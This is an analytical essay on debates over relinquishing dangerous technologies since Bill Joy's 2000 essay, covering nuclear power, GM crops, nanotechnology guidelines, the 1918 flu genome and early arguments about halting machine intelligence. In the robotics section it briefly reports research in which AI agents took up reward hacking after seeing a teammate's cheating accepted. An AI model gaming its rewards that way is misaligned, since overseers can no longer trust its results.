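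### Nuclear power and modified crops since 2000

Brown and Duguid chose nuclear power and genetically modified crops as their examples of how social forces affect technology. Events over the next quarter-century supported their argument about nuclear power but mostly contradicted the one about crops.

In 1974 experts were still predicting that the United States would have 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it had about 100. *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight* (Green, 2026) reports that 411 reactors were operating worldwide in July 2026, compared with 438 in 2002. Nuclear power's share of electricity fell from 17.5 percent in 1996 to 8.8 percent in 2025. Green is a critic of the industry, but the *Executive Summary* (2026) of the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, gives nearly the same share. Both report that total output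 reached a record in 2025. Outside China, however, output was 14 percent below its 2006 level.

Social restraint on nuclear power may now be weakening. World Nuclear News' *Energy crisis reinforces comeback of nuclear power, says IEA* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency raised its forecast for nuclear power in November 2026, mainly because war in the Middle East had disrupted energy supplies. A month earlier, Deccan Chronicle's *Nuclear Power Could More Than Triple by 2060, UN Agency Says* (2026) reported an even more optimistic projection. Forecasts of nuclear power have a poor record, as the forecast of 4,000 plants shows. But if these two are right, social restraint lasted only until energy security mattered more to governments.

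Nuclear power is also an easy case because a power plant is large, expensive and impossible to hide, and a government can refuse to license it. Joy argued that the new technologies would lack these features. Cost and protest both held back power plants, but they did less to stop bombs. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea followed in 2006. Karin suspected that fear had kept people from making the best use of nuclear power. The World Nuclear Association estimates that nuclear plants have avoided 43.6 billion tonnes of emissions since 1970, so building fewer of them probably led to higher emissions.

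Brown and Duguid described consumer boycotts of genetically modified crops in several countries and farmers who uprooted their crops. Aventis had earned less than $1 million by licensing StarLink, a modified corn, and was spending hundreds of millions to deal with contaminated harvests. Brown and Duguid also quoted a supporter of the technology who had declared that "Food Biotech" was dead.

Farmers did not relinquish genetically modified crops. They planted about 44 million hectares of them in 2000 and about 190 million in 2019, according to ISAAA, an organization that promotes agricultural biotechnology. In the United States, modified varieties came to fill most corn, soybean and cotton fields. Europe still grew very little, but it imported modified soybeans for animal feed.

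Opponents had more success against particular products. After protests, Monsanto suspended its research on seeds that grow into sterile plants, and no company has brought such seeds to market since. But opponents did not reliably target the most dangerous products. The Philippines approved the planting of golden rice, which Joy thought was probably a good thing, in 2021, but a court there revoked the permit in 2024.

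Social forces therefore do restrain technologies, but unevenly. A European who does not want to eat genetically modified corn benefits from European rules even if Americans grow it. Similar rules would do little to protect Europeans from an engineered disease released in America.

### Machines and five-year-olds

Brown and Duguid were most confident about robotics. They wrote in 2000 that computer science had come hardly any closer to building a machine that could learn, use language, show common sense or deal with people as well as a five-year-old can. Many experts agreed. Participants at a robotics conference at MIT that year collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale of zero to five.

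By 2026 the claim about language was out of date. AI systems converse fluently in dozens of languages and answer most everyday common-sense questions far better than a small child. The claim about learning has held up better. A five-year-old has heard at most tens of millions of words, while developers train language models on trillions. Children also learn to dress, climb and tidy up in unfamiliar homes, which is still difficult for robots.

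Brown and Duguid also listed things that artificial life would have to do before it could threaten society, beginning with entering a debate. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. The list also included committee meetings, unions and cartels, because Brown and Duguid thought that robots' greatest handicap was having no social existence. AI agents now work in teams and influence one another, sometimes badly. In experiments by Sumer Vaid, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026), 94 percent of agents that had rarely cheated alone cheated after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted.

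Other critics made similar mistakes. Davies argued in *Letters to the Editor* that AI was limited by how poorly people understood intelligence, since much AI research did not even use the full power of the computers of the time. Developers later made most of their progress by training large neural networks on far more powerful computers, without first understanding intelligence deeply. Raj Reddy, founder of Carnegie Mellon's robotics institute, said at a conference in October 2000 that society would not invest billions of dollars in robots that exceed human capabilities (reported in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*). Companies now spend far more than that on AI, though mostly on software and data centers rather than robots.

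None of this proves that Joy was right about the danger, because a machine can talk better than a child without displacing anybody. But critics can no longer dismiss him by saying that capable machines are too far away to matter.

### Judging a technology in advance

Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, objected in *Not By Reason Alone* (MIT Technology Review, 2000) that people almost never foresee what an invention will do. For example, the developers of the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, wanted to avoid buying expensive computers for every contractor, and radar was a military invention that became essential to civil aviation. People still disagree about whether cars have been good for society, and Joy wanted them to make such judgments before a technology existed.

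Dertouzos proposed waiting to see whether the dangers had any support beyond imagination, while staying ready to stop when danger was imminent. His examples show that people cannot predict all the uses of a technology, but relinquishment does not require them to. Ray Kurzweil replied in an exchange published in January 2001 that nobody has to foresee every use of biotechnology to see the danger if every college laboratory can make a self-replicating pathogen (Kurzweil and Dertouzos, in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*).

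If nobody can judge a technology in advance, nobody can be confident that it is safe either, or that continuing is better than stopping. The advice to stop when danger is imminent works only if people recognize the danger while they still have time to act. They may not have that time with a technology that copies itself, because the first clear evidence of danger may be its release.

In the same exchange Dertouzos argued that technology would not tip the balance toward evil, because the ratio of good to evil people stays about the same through the ages. Joy could accept that the ratio is constant and still reject the conclusion. If one person in a million would commit mass murder, there were about 6,000 such people in 2000, and they are far more dangerous with a virus than with a knife.

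Nathan Myhrvold, then on leave from his job as Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Markoff that people had made apocalyptic predictions about technology for as long as there had been technology. That history is a reason to demand good evidence for new predictions, but it is weaker evidence that they are false, because nobody would be around to record a correct prediction of human extinction.

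### Getting billions of people to agree

The philosopher Max More led the Extropy Institute, which championed using technology to transcend human limits. In *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he argued that relinquishment was both unworkable and unethical. Joy hoped that people might agree "as a species" on what to give up, but More wrote that six billion people would never do so when the technologies could bring wealth, health and military power. People had already failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, he argued, even though these are terrifying and relatively easy to detect.

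Partial compliance was an even greater worry for More than failure to agree. If careful developers stopped and careless or malicious ones continued, the careful would lose the knowledge they needed to defend themselves. He therefore wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster. He accepted that developers might voluntarily avoid some dangerous designs where safer ones existed. For example, they could build nanomachines that stop working without a rare ingredient, or that carry incomplete instructions and depend on signals from an outside controller. But he expected reckless developers to refuse even that. Kurzweil made a similar argument about driving research underground, though he thought narrower relinquishment should have a larger role. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the safety of advanced AI, replied separately in 2001.

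Postrel argued that if anyone could do the forbidden work with ordinary equipment, inspectors would have to watch every garage, basement and bathroom on the planet. Trei (2000), in *Bill Joy suggests limits to freedom and research*, had warned about the threat to liberty within days of the essay's publication. The novelist Vernor Vinge wrote to Wired that kinds of relinquishment which require "nonrelinquished enforcement" are probably bad. A government that used intelligent machines to prevent anyone else from building them would have a monopoly on the technology instead of relinquishing it.

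The critics chose some of their historical examples badly. Postrel pointed to Baghdad as proof that a government can hide forbidden weapons. After the invasion of 2003, American-led inspectors found no stockpiles of them and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991. A critique excerpted in *Article critiquing Bill Joy* (2000) named both Iraq and North Korea as places where nuclear controls had failed. It was right about North Korea, which tested a nuclear bomb six years later, but Iraq had no active nuclear weapons program in 2000. Outsiders could not tell this at the time, however, so Iraq is an awkward example for Joy too.

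The same critique blamed a British law of 1875 for the German missiles that fell on London in the Second World War, because the law had barred private experiments with explosives and rockets. The analogy is poor because the German army paid for its missiles, and a law on private experiments did not stop the British army from doing the same.

Defenders of relinquishment have a stronger answer to More's objection than the hope that everyone will comply. He assumed that holdouts would progress just as well without the careful developers, but holdouts may depend on those developers' work. Leading laboratories train scientists, publish methods and buy the equipment that keeps suppliers in business. If those laboratories stopped, a terrorist group would have less to copy. A country can also give up a weapon without giving up its defenses against it. The United States, as Postrel noted, renounced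 biological weapons but kept its public health agency and continued to vaccinate its soldiers. She used this example to argue for resilience, but it also supports relinquishing part of a field.

### Illness and death

More's moral objection was that Joy considered the dangers of these technologies but not their benefits. Billions of people suffered from diseases that genetics and nanotechnology might cure, and implants were already restoring hearing and sight. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's Wager, the argument that a person should believe in God because belief requires little and might bring an infinite reward. He thought Joy had made relinquishment look like an obvious choice by ignoring what people would lose. He also called aging and death a "serial extinction of humanity", which attracts less alarm because it kills people one at a time.

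Joy accepted that relinquishment could lead to deaths. According to a press report of early 2001, reposted in *Re: Bill Joy again*, he suggested in San Francisco that science should perhaps stop manipulating genes even if gene therapy could save a child from incurable cancer. He said that he could imagine "letting someone suffer to protect the group", and that people had walked out when he said so before. Genetic research did eventually bring medical benefits. In 2023, for example, Britain approved the first treatment based on CRISPR gene editing, for two inherited blood disorders.

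More's moral objection rests heavily on his practical one, because he believed that relinquishment would not reduce the risk of human extinction. By a rough calculation, reducing that risk by one percentage point in 2000 would have saved an expected 60 million of the six billion people alive, somewhat more than the number who died of all causes that year. Relinquishment that achieved such a reduction could delay medical progress considerably and still save more lives than the delay lost, even without counting future generations. If it achieved no reduction, it would cause deaths without preventing any.

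Max More wrote that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it might not be the most ethical choice, because he valued knowledge and progress above mere survival. No estimate of risk could settle that disagreement with Joy. However, accepting a danger for oneself is different from imposing it on people who would rather survive.

### A formula for the dispute

Some of these disagreements become clearer with a little algebra. Suppose that only two outcomes are possible after a call for relinquishment: either everyone complies or only the careful do. Let

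- *r*0 be the risk of catastrophe without relinquishment,
- *r*1 the risk if everyone complies,
- *r*2 the risk if only the careful comply, and
- *q* the chance that everyone complies.

Relinquishment then lowers the risk when

*q* · *r*1 + (1 − *q*) · *r*2 < *r*0.

If partial compliance is more dangerous than no relinquishment, and full compliance is less dangerous, this is the same as

*q* > (*r*2 − *r*0) / (*r*2 − *r*1).

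The values *r*0 = 0.30, *r*1 = 0.05 and *r*2 = 0.40 are only illustrative, though the first matches the figure Joy quoted from John Leslie. With these values, asking people to relinquish lowers the risk only if the chance of full compliance exceeds 0.10 / 0.35, or about 29 percent. Max More put that chance at practically zero, in which case asking would raise the risk from 30 to about 40 percent.

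The threshold moves a great deal when the other values change:

| Change to the illustrative values | Reason for the change | Full compliance must be likelier than |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 29% |
| *r*0 falls to 0.10 | Society restrains the technologies anyway, as Brown and Duguid expected | 86% |
| *r*1 rises to 0.20 | Enforcement creates dangers of its own, as Postrel feared | 50% |
| *r*2 falls to 0.30 | Holdouts are no more dangerous when the careful stop | 0% |
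| All three risks halve | Joy exaggerated every danger equally | 29% |

The second row is a little unfair to Joy, since social forces that restrain everyone would probably restrain the holdouts too and lower *r*2. In the last row, reducing all the risks by the same factor shrinks the possible gain but leaves the threshold unchanged. A critic who thinks Joy exaggerated all the risks by the same factor has therefore not shown that relinquishment would increase the danger.

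The formula leaves out the benefits people would give up. Let *c* be their value as a fraction of the value of what a catastrophe would destroy. Relinquishment is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than *c*. With the original values and *c* = 0.05, the required chance of compliance rises from 29 to 43 percent. If *c* is 0.25 or more, relinquishment is not worthwhile even when everyone is certain to comply. Halving the three risks halves that limit to 0.125, so exaggerating the risks does matter to someone who cares about benefits such as cures.

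Dertouzos would probably have refused to fill in any of these numbers. The formula cannot resolve that objection, but it shows that a decision to continue also depends on the numbers.

The formula also treats compliance as all or nothing, when in practice some careless developers might stop and some careful ones might not. The value of *q* depends on how much people are asked to give up. A narrower request might win more agreement, but it would leave more dangerous work legal and so raise *r*1. The formula also leaves out how long a ban lasts. A ban that held for 20 years and then collapsed would count as a failure of compliance, although a vaccine developed in those 20 years might save more people than the ban itself.

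## Giving up dangerous designs instead of whole fields

Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy in *Promise + Peril*. He shared most of Joy's fears but disagreed about the remedy. He expected that ordinary biotechnology laboratories would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb, and he often ended up defending Joy when other critics called the dangers impossible.

Kurzweil distinguished three levels of relinquishment. People could give up all technology, as Kaczynski wanted; whole fields such as nanotechnology, as Kurzweil thought Joy wanted; or only particular designs and uses. He considered only this last kind, fine-grained relinquishment, to be acceptable. Joy's own wording mostly fits the fine-grained kind too, so the two men agreed more than their reputations suggest. Kurzweil wrote that any disagreement between them was about "granularity".

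He did not think fine-grained relinquishment would be enough by itself. He also wanted regulators, defenses tailored to each technology, and computer-assisted surveillance by the police.

### Entanglement, secrecy and competition

Kurzweil rejected broad relinquishment mainly because the good and bad uses of a technology depend on the same knowledge. He quoted Kaczynski, who had also written the passage that troubled Joy, but named him only after the quotation. Kaczynski argued that medicine needs progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computing, so people cannot keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad. He concluded that people should give up everything. Kurzweil thought the benefits were worth the danger, and asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that researchers were canceling all bioengineered treatments.

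Taken literally, this argument also rules out Kurzweil's own proposal, because if nobody can separate the good from the bad, nobody can give up particular designs either. He needs a weaker version, in which useful and dangerous technologies depend on the same knowledge but often have separate designs. A chemist who learns to position molecules precisely could help build either a factory or a free-living replicator, but these are different machines, so a rule can forbid one without the other. The weaker version suits genetics less well, because the dangerous item may be information that vaccine makers also use, such as a pathogen's gene sequence.

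Kurzweil also expected a ban on a whole field to push it underground, where terrorists might have a monopoly on the expertise. A narrow ban only partly solves this problem, since terrorists who want a forbidden weapon would ignore it too. But a ban on all nanotechnology would also turn people developing better batteries or cancer drugs into lawbreakers, while a ban on free-living replicators would affect few honest engineers. Inspectors enforcing the narrow ban would therefore have fewer suspects to watch, and law-abiding laboratories would keep the knowledge they need to build defenses. However, the field's general tools would continue to improve and spread, making the forbidden design easier to build every year.

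His third reason was competition. He called giving up technological advancement "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". A rule against only the dangerous design does much less economic harm, provided that a safe design works about as well. If the dangerous design is cheaper or more powerful, companies and armies will still be tempted to use it.

Kurzweil was still making this case at a 2009 conference, which The New Atlantis (2009) covered. He again mentioned lost benefits and underground development, but his other objection was now that only totalitarian governments could enforce relinquishment. This fits awkwardly with his 2000 essay, in which he wanted more police surveillance and pointed out that intelligence agencies already searched telephone calls for particular words. Even a narrow ban would need some surveillance, though perhaps less than a broad one.

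### The comparison with computer viruses

Kurzweil used computer viruses to test his optimism. When viruses first appeared, people feared they would eventually destroy the networks they spread through. But programmers developed an "immune system" of defensive software. Kurzweil put the damage at much less than one-tenth of 1 percent of the benefit people get from computers and communication links.

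Kurzweil gave no calculation for his figure of less than a tenth of a percent, and it may well be too low. Some widely quoted estimates put the damage from a single worm, ILOVEYOU, which spread in May 2000, at about $10 billion. For that to be less than a tenth of a percent of the benefit of computers, the benefit would have to be more than $10 trillion a year, or nearly a third of the world's economic output at the time. But estimates of virus damage are rough and often inflated, and people might value their computers at far more than they pay for them. Even if the true share were ten times Kurzweil's figure, the damage would be about 1 percent of the benefit, and hardly anyone would give up computing to avoid that.

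A bigger problem is that the ratio of past damage to past benefit is little help in judging the worst case. Joy was worried about extinction, and a technology could do far more good than harm every year until it caused extinction. Computers are also easier to protect than people. Owners can disconnect a computer, erase it and restore a backup, and a software company can send the same repair to millions of machines in a day.

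Kurzweil anticipated part of this objection. He agreed that computer viruses are rarely deadly, but thought this strengthened his argument, because people are more willing to release something that seems harmless and society is more relaxed about stopping it. He expected a much stronger response to a lethal replicator.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, companies had vaccines in use within a year of the publication of the virus's genome, faster than for any earlier new disease. Even so, the World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Kurzweil was therefore right that people would try much harder, but even a very determined response can be too slow.

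The law on computer viruses is a form of fine-grained relinquishment. Many countries forbid releasing malicious programs but allow nearly everything else people do with computers. Criminals break these laws constantly, and society copes because each violation usually does limited damage. Society could not count on the damage being limited if someone released a replicator that kills people.

### The Foresight guidelines

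Kurzweil's main example of fine-grained relinquishment came from the Foresight Institute, the nanotechnology organization Drexler had founded. Its guidelines began at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, more than a year before Joy's essay. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) reports that the participants were still debating whether their draft was ready to publish when the essay appeared. They invited Joy to a session in May 2000, where he suggested that developers should have to buy insurance, an idea he was still promoting in 2006. The first public version came out in June 2000.

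Its central rule is that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". The drafters used softer language about evolution, which they only discouraged. The Foresight Institute guidelines also contain several safeguards in case something goes wrong:

- Devices should depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature.
- Developers should program devices to stop working after a certain date.
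- Replicating systems should leave records that allow people to trace them.
- A device that carries its own blueprint should encrypt it, so that any copying error scrambles the whole blueprint.
- Only developers who accept the guidelines should have access to the manufacturing technology, although most finished products would be available to everyone.

The encryption rule is meant to prevent evolution. When a bacterium copies its DNA with one small error, the offspring usually still works, and occasionally it works better, which gives natural selection a change to build on. If a single error turned the entire blueprint into nonsense, selection would have no slightly different offspring to favor.

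### The broadcast architecture

Kurzweil also wanted to ban replicators that contain the instructions for copying themselves. He based this on the "broadcast architecture" of Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who had helped to invent public-key cryptography before he turned to nanotechnology. In Drexler's original design, each assembler carried a full set of instructions. By the end of 1992 Merkle had moved them out of the device altogether, as Freitas and Merkle explain. The system works as follows:

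1. A large, conventional computer stores the plans. The tiny devices that do the building contain none.
2. The computer works out the necessary movements and turns them into simple commands, such as "move your arm one nanometer to the left" (a nanometer is a billionth of a meter).
3. It broadcasts the commands to many devices at once. In one version the signals are pressure waves in the surrounding liquid, which a sensor on each device detects.
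4. Each device carries out a command when it arrives and does not need to remember it. After enough commands it will have built a copy of itself, or some other product if the operators have chosen a different plan.
5. When the signal stops, building stops. A device cannot finish a copy because it does not know what to do next, and one that escaped from the factory would have the same problem.

Merkle called these devices "gutless wonders". They would be smaller and simpler than assemblers with their own computers, and operators could quickly switch them to making something new. This matters for Kurzweil's argument about competition, because a company might choose the safer design to save money. However, the system's safety depends on who controls the transmitter, since an operator could still broadcast the plans for a weapon. A hostile engineer could also add a memory to the device.

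Kurzweil called the broadcast architecture impossible in biology because natural organisms carry their own instructions. A bacterium has a complete set in its DNA and copies it each time it divides, so there is no outside signal to turn off.

He was right about whole organisms, but cells do something similar internally. Freitas and Merkle point out that the DNA in a cell's nucleus is a central store of instructions. Chemical messages carry these to as many as ten million ribosomes, the structures that build proteins. No one can switch off this broadcast from outside, because every cell has its own transmitter and makes another when it divides.

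Biologists have since had more success with artificial "vitamins". In 2015 two American research teams reported that they had engineered bacteria that could not grow without an amino acid not found in nature. Design rules can therefore make some engineered organisms safer, as long as their designers want to follow the rules.

### Unwilling developers

More, who also favored safer designs, conceded that only willing developers would adopt them. The guidelines stated that a 99.99 percent effective ban would leave the technology to the 0.01 percent who evaded it. The Foresight Institute used this as an argument against relying on treaties, but it is an even stronger objection to voluntary guidelines.

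The drafters hoped to make compliance profitable. Developers who followed the rules might pay less for insurance, while those who refused would have less access to patents, technology and markets. Zyvex, which employed both Freitas and Merkle, endorsed the guidelines at once. Its president, Jim Von Ehr, suggested in the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) that funding agencies, including military ones, should require a pledge to follow them. These incentives could influence a company or a university, but they would do little to stop a terrorist group or a secret military program.

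Freitas and Merkle wanted to go further and forbid unsafe replicators under national and international law. To deal with lawbreakers, they relied on defenses like those already used against disease. Jacobstein also thought that monitoring and an artificial immune system might be necessary, because a determined adversary could get around most rules and built-in controls. He accepted that an attacker might turn such a system against itself, but argued that natural immune systems are useful even though they sometimes cause autoimmune disease. Fine-grained relinquishment therefore does not remove the need for the shields that Joy considered too dangerous to deploy.

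### The campaign for a moratorium

The Foresight guidelines mostly covered machines that nobody had built, while the ETC Group started with products that companies were already making. In July 2002 the group called for "an immediate moratorium on commercial production of new nanomaterials", according to The Kurzweil Library's *Call for moratorium on commercial nanomaterials* (2002). It cited speakers at an Environmental Protection Agency meeting who had said that nanoparticles were appearing in the livers of research animals, and it complained that no regulator was responsible for the new technology.

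ETC asked for more in its January 2003 report, "The Big Down". Semiconductor Digest (2003) wrote that the group now also wanted to shut down all research and development on molecular manufacturing, which means building products by positioning molecules. ETC was asking to give up a large part of nanotechnology, but not all of it, as Hughes later described the proposal.

In another statement, which the Lifeboat Foundation quotes, ETC asked for a moratorium on research into "molecular self-assembly and self-replication". Self-assembly is very different from self-replication. It happens whenever molecules arrange themselves into a structure, as soap molecules do when they form a bubble, even if the structure can't copy itself. A moratorium on studying self-assembly would have stopped a lot of harmless chemistry.

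ETC's director, Pat Mooney, worried less about gray goo than about "green goo", engineered living material that gets out of control. He said in Times Higher Education's *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers* that nobody needed to build mechanical replicators when yeast and fungi could already reproduce. Scientists often ridiculed the term, but the reasoning was sound, since making an existing replicator more dangerous is likely to be easier than building one from nothing.

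Nanotechnology experts had mixed reactions. Christine Peterson, the president of the Foresight Institute, told the Taipei Times (2003) that it was a mistake to make fun of Mooney. Kevin Ausman, who helped run a nanotechnology research center at Rice University, credited ETC with being the first nonscientific group to take up the toxicity of nanomaterials, but considered green goo science fiction. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Shutdown of nanotech irresponsible and dangerous, says CRN* (2003) attacked the idea of halting all nanotechnology research, although ETC had not asked for that.

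### What Britain and the United States did

In June 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate nanotechnology. Their report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (July 2004), considered and rejected a moratorium, but it recommended so many precautions that the ETC Group's *UK Report* (2004) called the rejection more political than scientific.

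The academies wanted ingredients in nanoparticle form to pass a full safety assessment before they went on sale, even if regulators had already approved the same substance in larger particles. ETC wondered whether this was a "de facto moratorium". The academies also recommended prohibiting the release of free nanoparticles to clean up pollution until researchers had studied the effects. This would have been a true moratorium, but it covered only one use, and scientists could meet the condition for lifting it. The European Union later adopted a milder measure, which since 2013 has required cosmetics companies to label ingredients in nanomaterial form.

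In the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), the U.S. Congress authorized about $3.7 billion over four years for nanotechnology research and development at five agencies. Less than 1 percent was for the Environmental Protection Agency. Congress also ordered the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study whether nanotechnology needed standards or guidelines, including for self-replicating machines and their release into nature.

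The Foresight guidelines had some influence on this part of the law. Peterson and Kurzweil, who was on the board of Zyvex, testified before Congress in April 2003, and congressional staff used the guidelines to draft an amendment. Freitas and Merkle complain that the final law called only for a study of molecular self-assembly, but they overlooked the next subsection, which covers self-replicating machines. Congress dropped one topic from the House's list, the distribution of molecular manufacturing technology, which Foresight wanted to restrict to responsible developers. It did not prohibit any design, and by 2016 it had appropriated about $21.8 billion for nanotechnology research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology*.

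### Factories without free-living replicators

Drexler and Chris Phoenix, a co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued for factories without replicators in their 2004 paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. They said such factories would also be simpler and more efficient. Drexler then wrote in Times Higher Education that nobody had an incentive to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator would require.

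Jacobstein used this argument to define the danger more precisely. An autonomous replicator needs both the machinery to build a copy of itself and the instructions for doing so. A machine on a molecular assembly line has neither. Outside the factory, it would be as inert as a light bulb removed from its socket.

Kurzweil (2006) thought this solution made the problem look smaller than it was, because such manufacturing still has self-replication "hidden within the system". He had a point, since factories that can make all the parts of another factory can multiply even though no single machine copies itself. But a factory that needs people to supply its materials and power cannot spread through a forest. Drexler and Phoenix had found a way to keep most of the benefits while giving up the most dangerous feature, which is the aim of fine-grained relinquishment.

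### Did anyone relinquish the assembler?

Examples of people deciding not to build self-replicating assemblers are hard to find, and no laboratory had a working one to abandon. Drexler said in ScienceBlog's 2004 article *Nanotechnology pioneer slays grey goo myth* that runaway replicators were possible in theory but that nobody could build them with the tools of the time.

Scientists also treated the subject as open to research. One task for a discussion group in the National Research Council's *Designing Nanostructures at the Interface between Biomedical and Physical Systems* (2005) was to "Build a Synthetic Self-Replicator", and the questions for the group included how to make replicators more robust and longer-lived. The council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), the review that Congress had ordered, concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what molecular manufacturing would be able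 to do, and recommended experiments to find out.

Drexler complained that talk of gray goo had hampered serious debate about nanotechnology, and fear may also have made agencies reluctant to fund his kind of research. But many chemists doubted that his assemblers could ever work, which was reason enough not to fund them. Most likely, then, assemblers never became feasible and the guidelines asked developers to give up something they could not have built anyway. Nobody knows whether developers would have followed the guidelines if free-living replicators had become possible and profitable.

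Biologists came closer to relinquishment in December 2024, when 38 scientists warned in the journal Science against creating "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. Nobody could make such bacteria yet, but some of the scientists had been working toward them and decided to stop.

### The 1918 influenza genome

In 2005 Joy and Kurzweil agreed on a narrow restriction. Scientists had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which killed perhaps 50 million people, and the United States government had put its full genome in a public database. In *Recipe for Destruction*, a New York Times article published that October, they called publishing the genome "extremely foolish" and compared it to the design of a weapon of mass destruction. They wanted scientific organizations to agree internationally to limit such publications. They also called for a new Manhattan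 Project to develop defenses against viruses.

Joy and Kurzweil could each support this without giving up much of their earlier positions. Joy had always wanted to limit the pursuit of certain knowledge, and now he asked only to limit its distribution. Kurzweil could accept a restriction on one dangerous item that left the rest of influenza research alone. Joy's position changed more on defenses. In 2000 he had dismissed shields against all three of the technologies he warned about, but now he was asking the government to pay for one.

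Many scientists disagreed with Joy and Kurzweil. Researchers could use the genome to learn why the virus was so deadly and to check whether existing drugs and vaccines worked against it. A federal biosecurity advisory board had considered the reconstruction before publication and supported publishing it. Joy and Kurzweil could reply that a restriction need not stop this research if qualified scientists still had access, although someone would have to decide who was qualified.

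Their article also came too late to keep this genome secret. The government had already released it, and anyone could have copied it. A rule against publishing dangerous information works only if someone applies it before publication, when the researchers may be the only people who know what they have found.

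## Early arguments over stopping machine intelligence

Most people who expected an intelligence explosion shared Joy's fear of it but rejected relinquishment. They believed that intelligent machines were coming, unlike critics who thought them too far off to matter, and that no law could keep everyone from building one. Between 1993 and 2019, a few writers disagreed, or at least looked for ways to delay the explosion.

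### Competition between builders

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993) expected people to be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He considered human extinction one possible result, and perhaps not the scariest. He allowed that superhuman intelligence might never arrive, because single neurons might do far more computing than most scientists believed. In that case, the computers of 1992 could have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. But he was sure that if machines could become superhuman, they would.

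Vinge's reason was that every advance in automation brings such a large competitive advantage, whether economic, military or even artistic, that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought this would hold even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He used the same reasoning against building safety rules into the machines. Rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, so competitors would prefer unrestricted machines.

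A prohibition would also have to cover much more than AI. Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might come from computer networks, biology, or closer links between people and computers. He considered the last of these a much easier route than AI, and ordinary projects were already advancing it, though most of their developers did not see their work as a path to superhuman intelligence.

Vinge's argument is weaker for frightened governments than he supposed. Suppose that leading is worth 10 points to a state and falling behind costs it 10. If anyone builds a superhuman machine, there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that costs every state 100 points. One state's expected results are then:

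| | Rival stops | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **This state stops** | 0 | −30 |
| **This state builds** | −10 | −20 |

A state does better by making the same choice it expects its rival to make, whether to stop or to build. With these invented numbers, a state should stop if it is more than 50 percent confident that its rival will. If the chance of catastrophe were below 10 percent, building would be better whatever the rival did. Competition therefore makes a ban fail when governments think the danger is small or do not trust each other, but shared fear makes an agreement easier to keep.

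Vinge could reply that governments never face this choice so clearly, because automation advances in small, profitable steps and nobody knows which step is the last safe one. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Carl Shulman thought that fear of such a destabilizing technology might lead governments to cooperate more than usual. By contrast, the economist James Miller expected most nations to cheat on a treaty because secret work would be easy, and thought that a nation losing the race might even launch a nuclear attack. Of these arguments, only Miller's assumption about secrecy depends on the price of computers.

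### Inventions that must never happen once

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) rejected relinquishment at greater length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He wrote the book for the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that had started a project to build "Friendly" AI, meaning AI that benefits people and does not harm them, so he was defending his own organization's plans as well as analyzing a policy.

Yudkowsky distinguished technologies by what their opponents have to achieve. Opponents of cloning or genetically modified food can succeed by keeping them rare, because a few clones produced in secret would hardly change society. He called AI and nanotechnology "catalytic". Relinquishing a catalytic technology means preventing anyone from ever developing it, which he saw no way to do.

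AI is catalytic in this sense only if the first machine of the right kind soon becomes too powerful to contain or its makers cannot stop others from copying it.

Like Max More, Yudkowsky thought that Joy assumed a unity humanity does not have when he spoke of what "we" must relinquish. If "we" could decide not to develop AI, Yudkowsky argued, "we" could more easily end world hunger or turn every country into a liberal democracy. He suggested that anyone who claimed they could turn the whole planet away from computing should first get rid of nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

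The comparison with hunger is not quite fair, because ending hunger requires a great many people to act, while stopping AI requires inaction from those able to build it. If only three companies could build it, "we" would be a small group. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, uses an idea called the unilateralist's curse to explain why the number of capable developers matters even if all of them mean well. Suppose each developer independently has a 5 percent chance of mistaking a dangerous machine for a safe one. With ten developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. With fifty, it is about 92 percent.

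### The harm done by a failed ban

Yudkowsky, who later favored a halt, argued in 2001 that trying to relinquish AI and failing would be worse than not trying. In an example with invented odds, one plan has a 5 percent chance of avoiding all existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's potential) and a 95 percent chance of facing a 90 percent risk. The other plan carries a 20 percent risk. He feared that some people might prefer the first plan, even though its total risk is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 percent. With the other numbers unchanged, it would be the better plan only if its chance of success were above about 78 percent.

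The example assumes that failure makes the danger much worse. Yudkowsky gave several reasons why a failed ban on AI might do so:

- AI projects would disappear from public view, and countries or factions that cared less about safety would take the lead.
- Researchers could no longer spread and improve a theory of how to make AI friendly.
- Computers would continue to improve while AI research slowed, so the eventual builders would need less skill and might understand less about what they were building.
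- AI would arrive later relative to nanotechnology, which he hoped a friendly AI would help people control.

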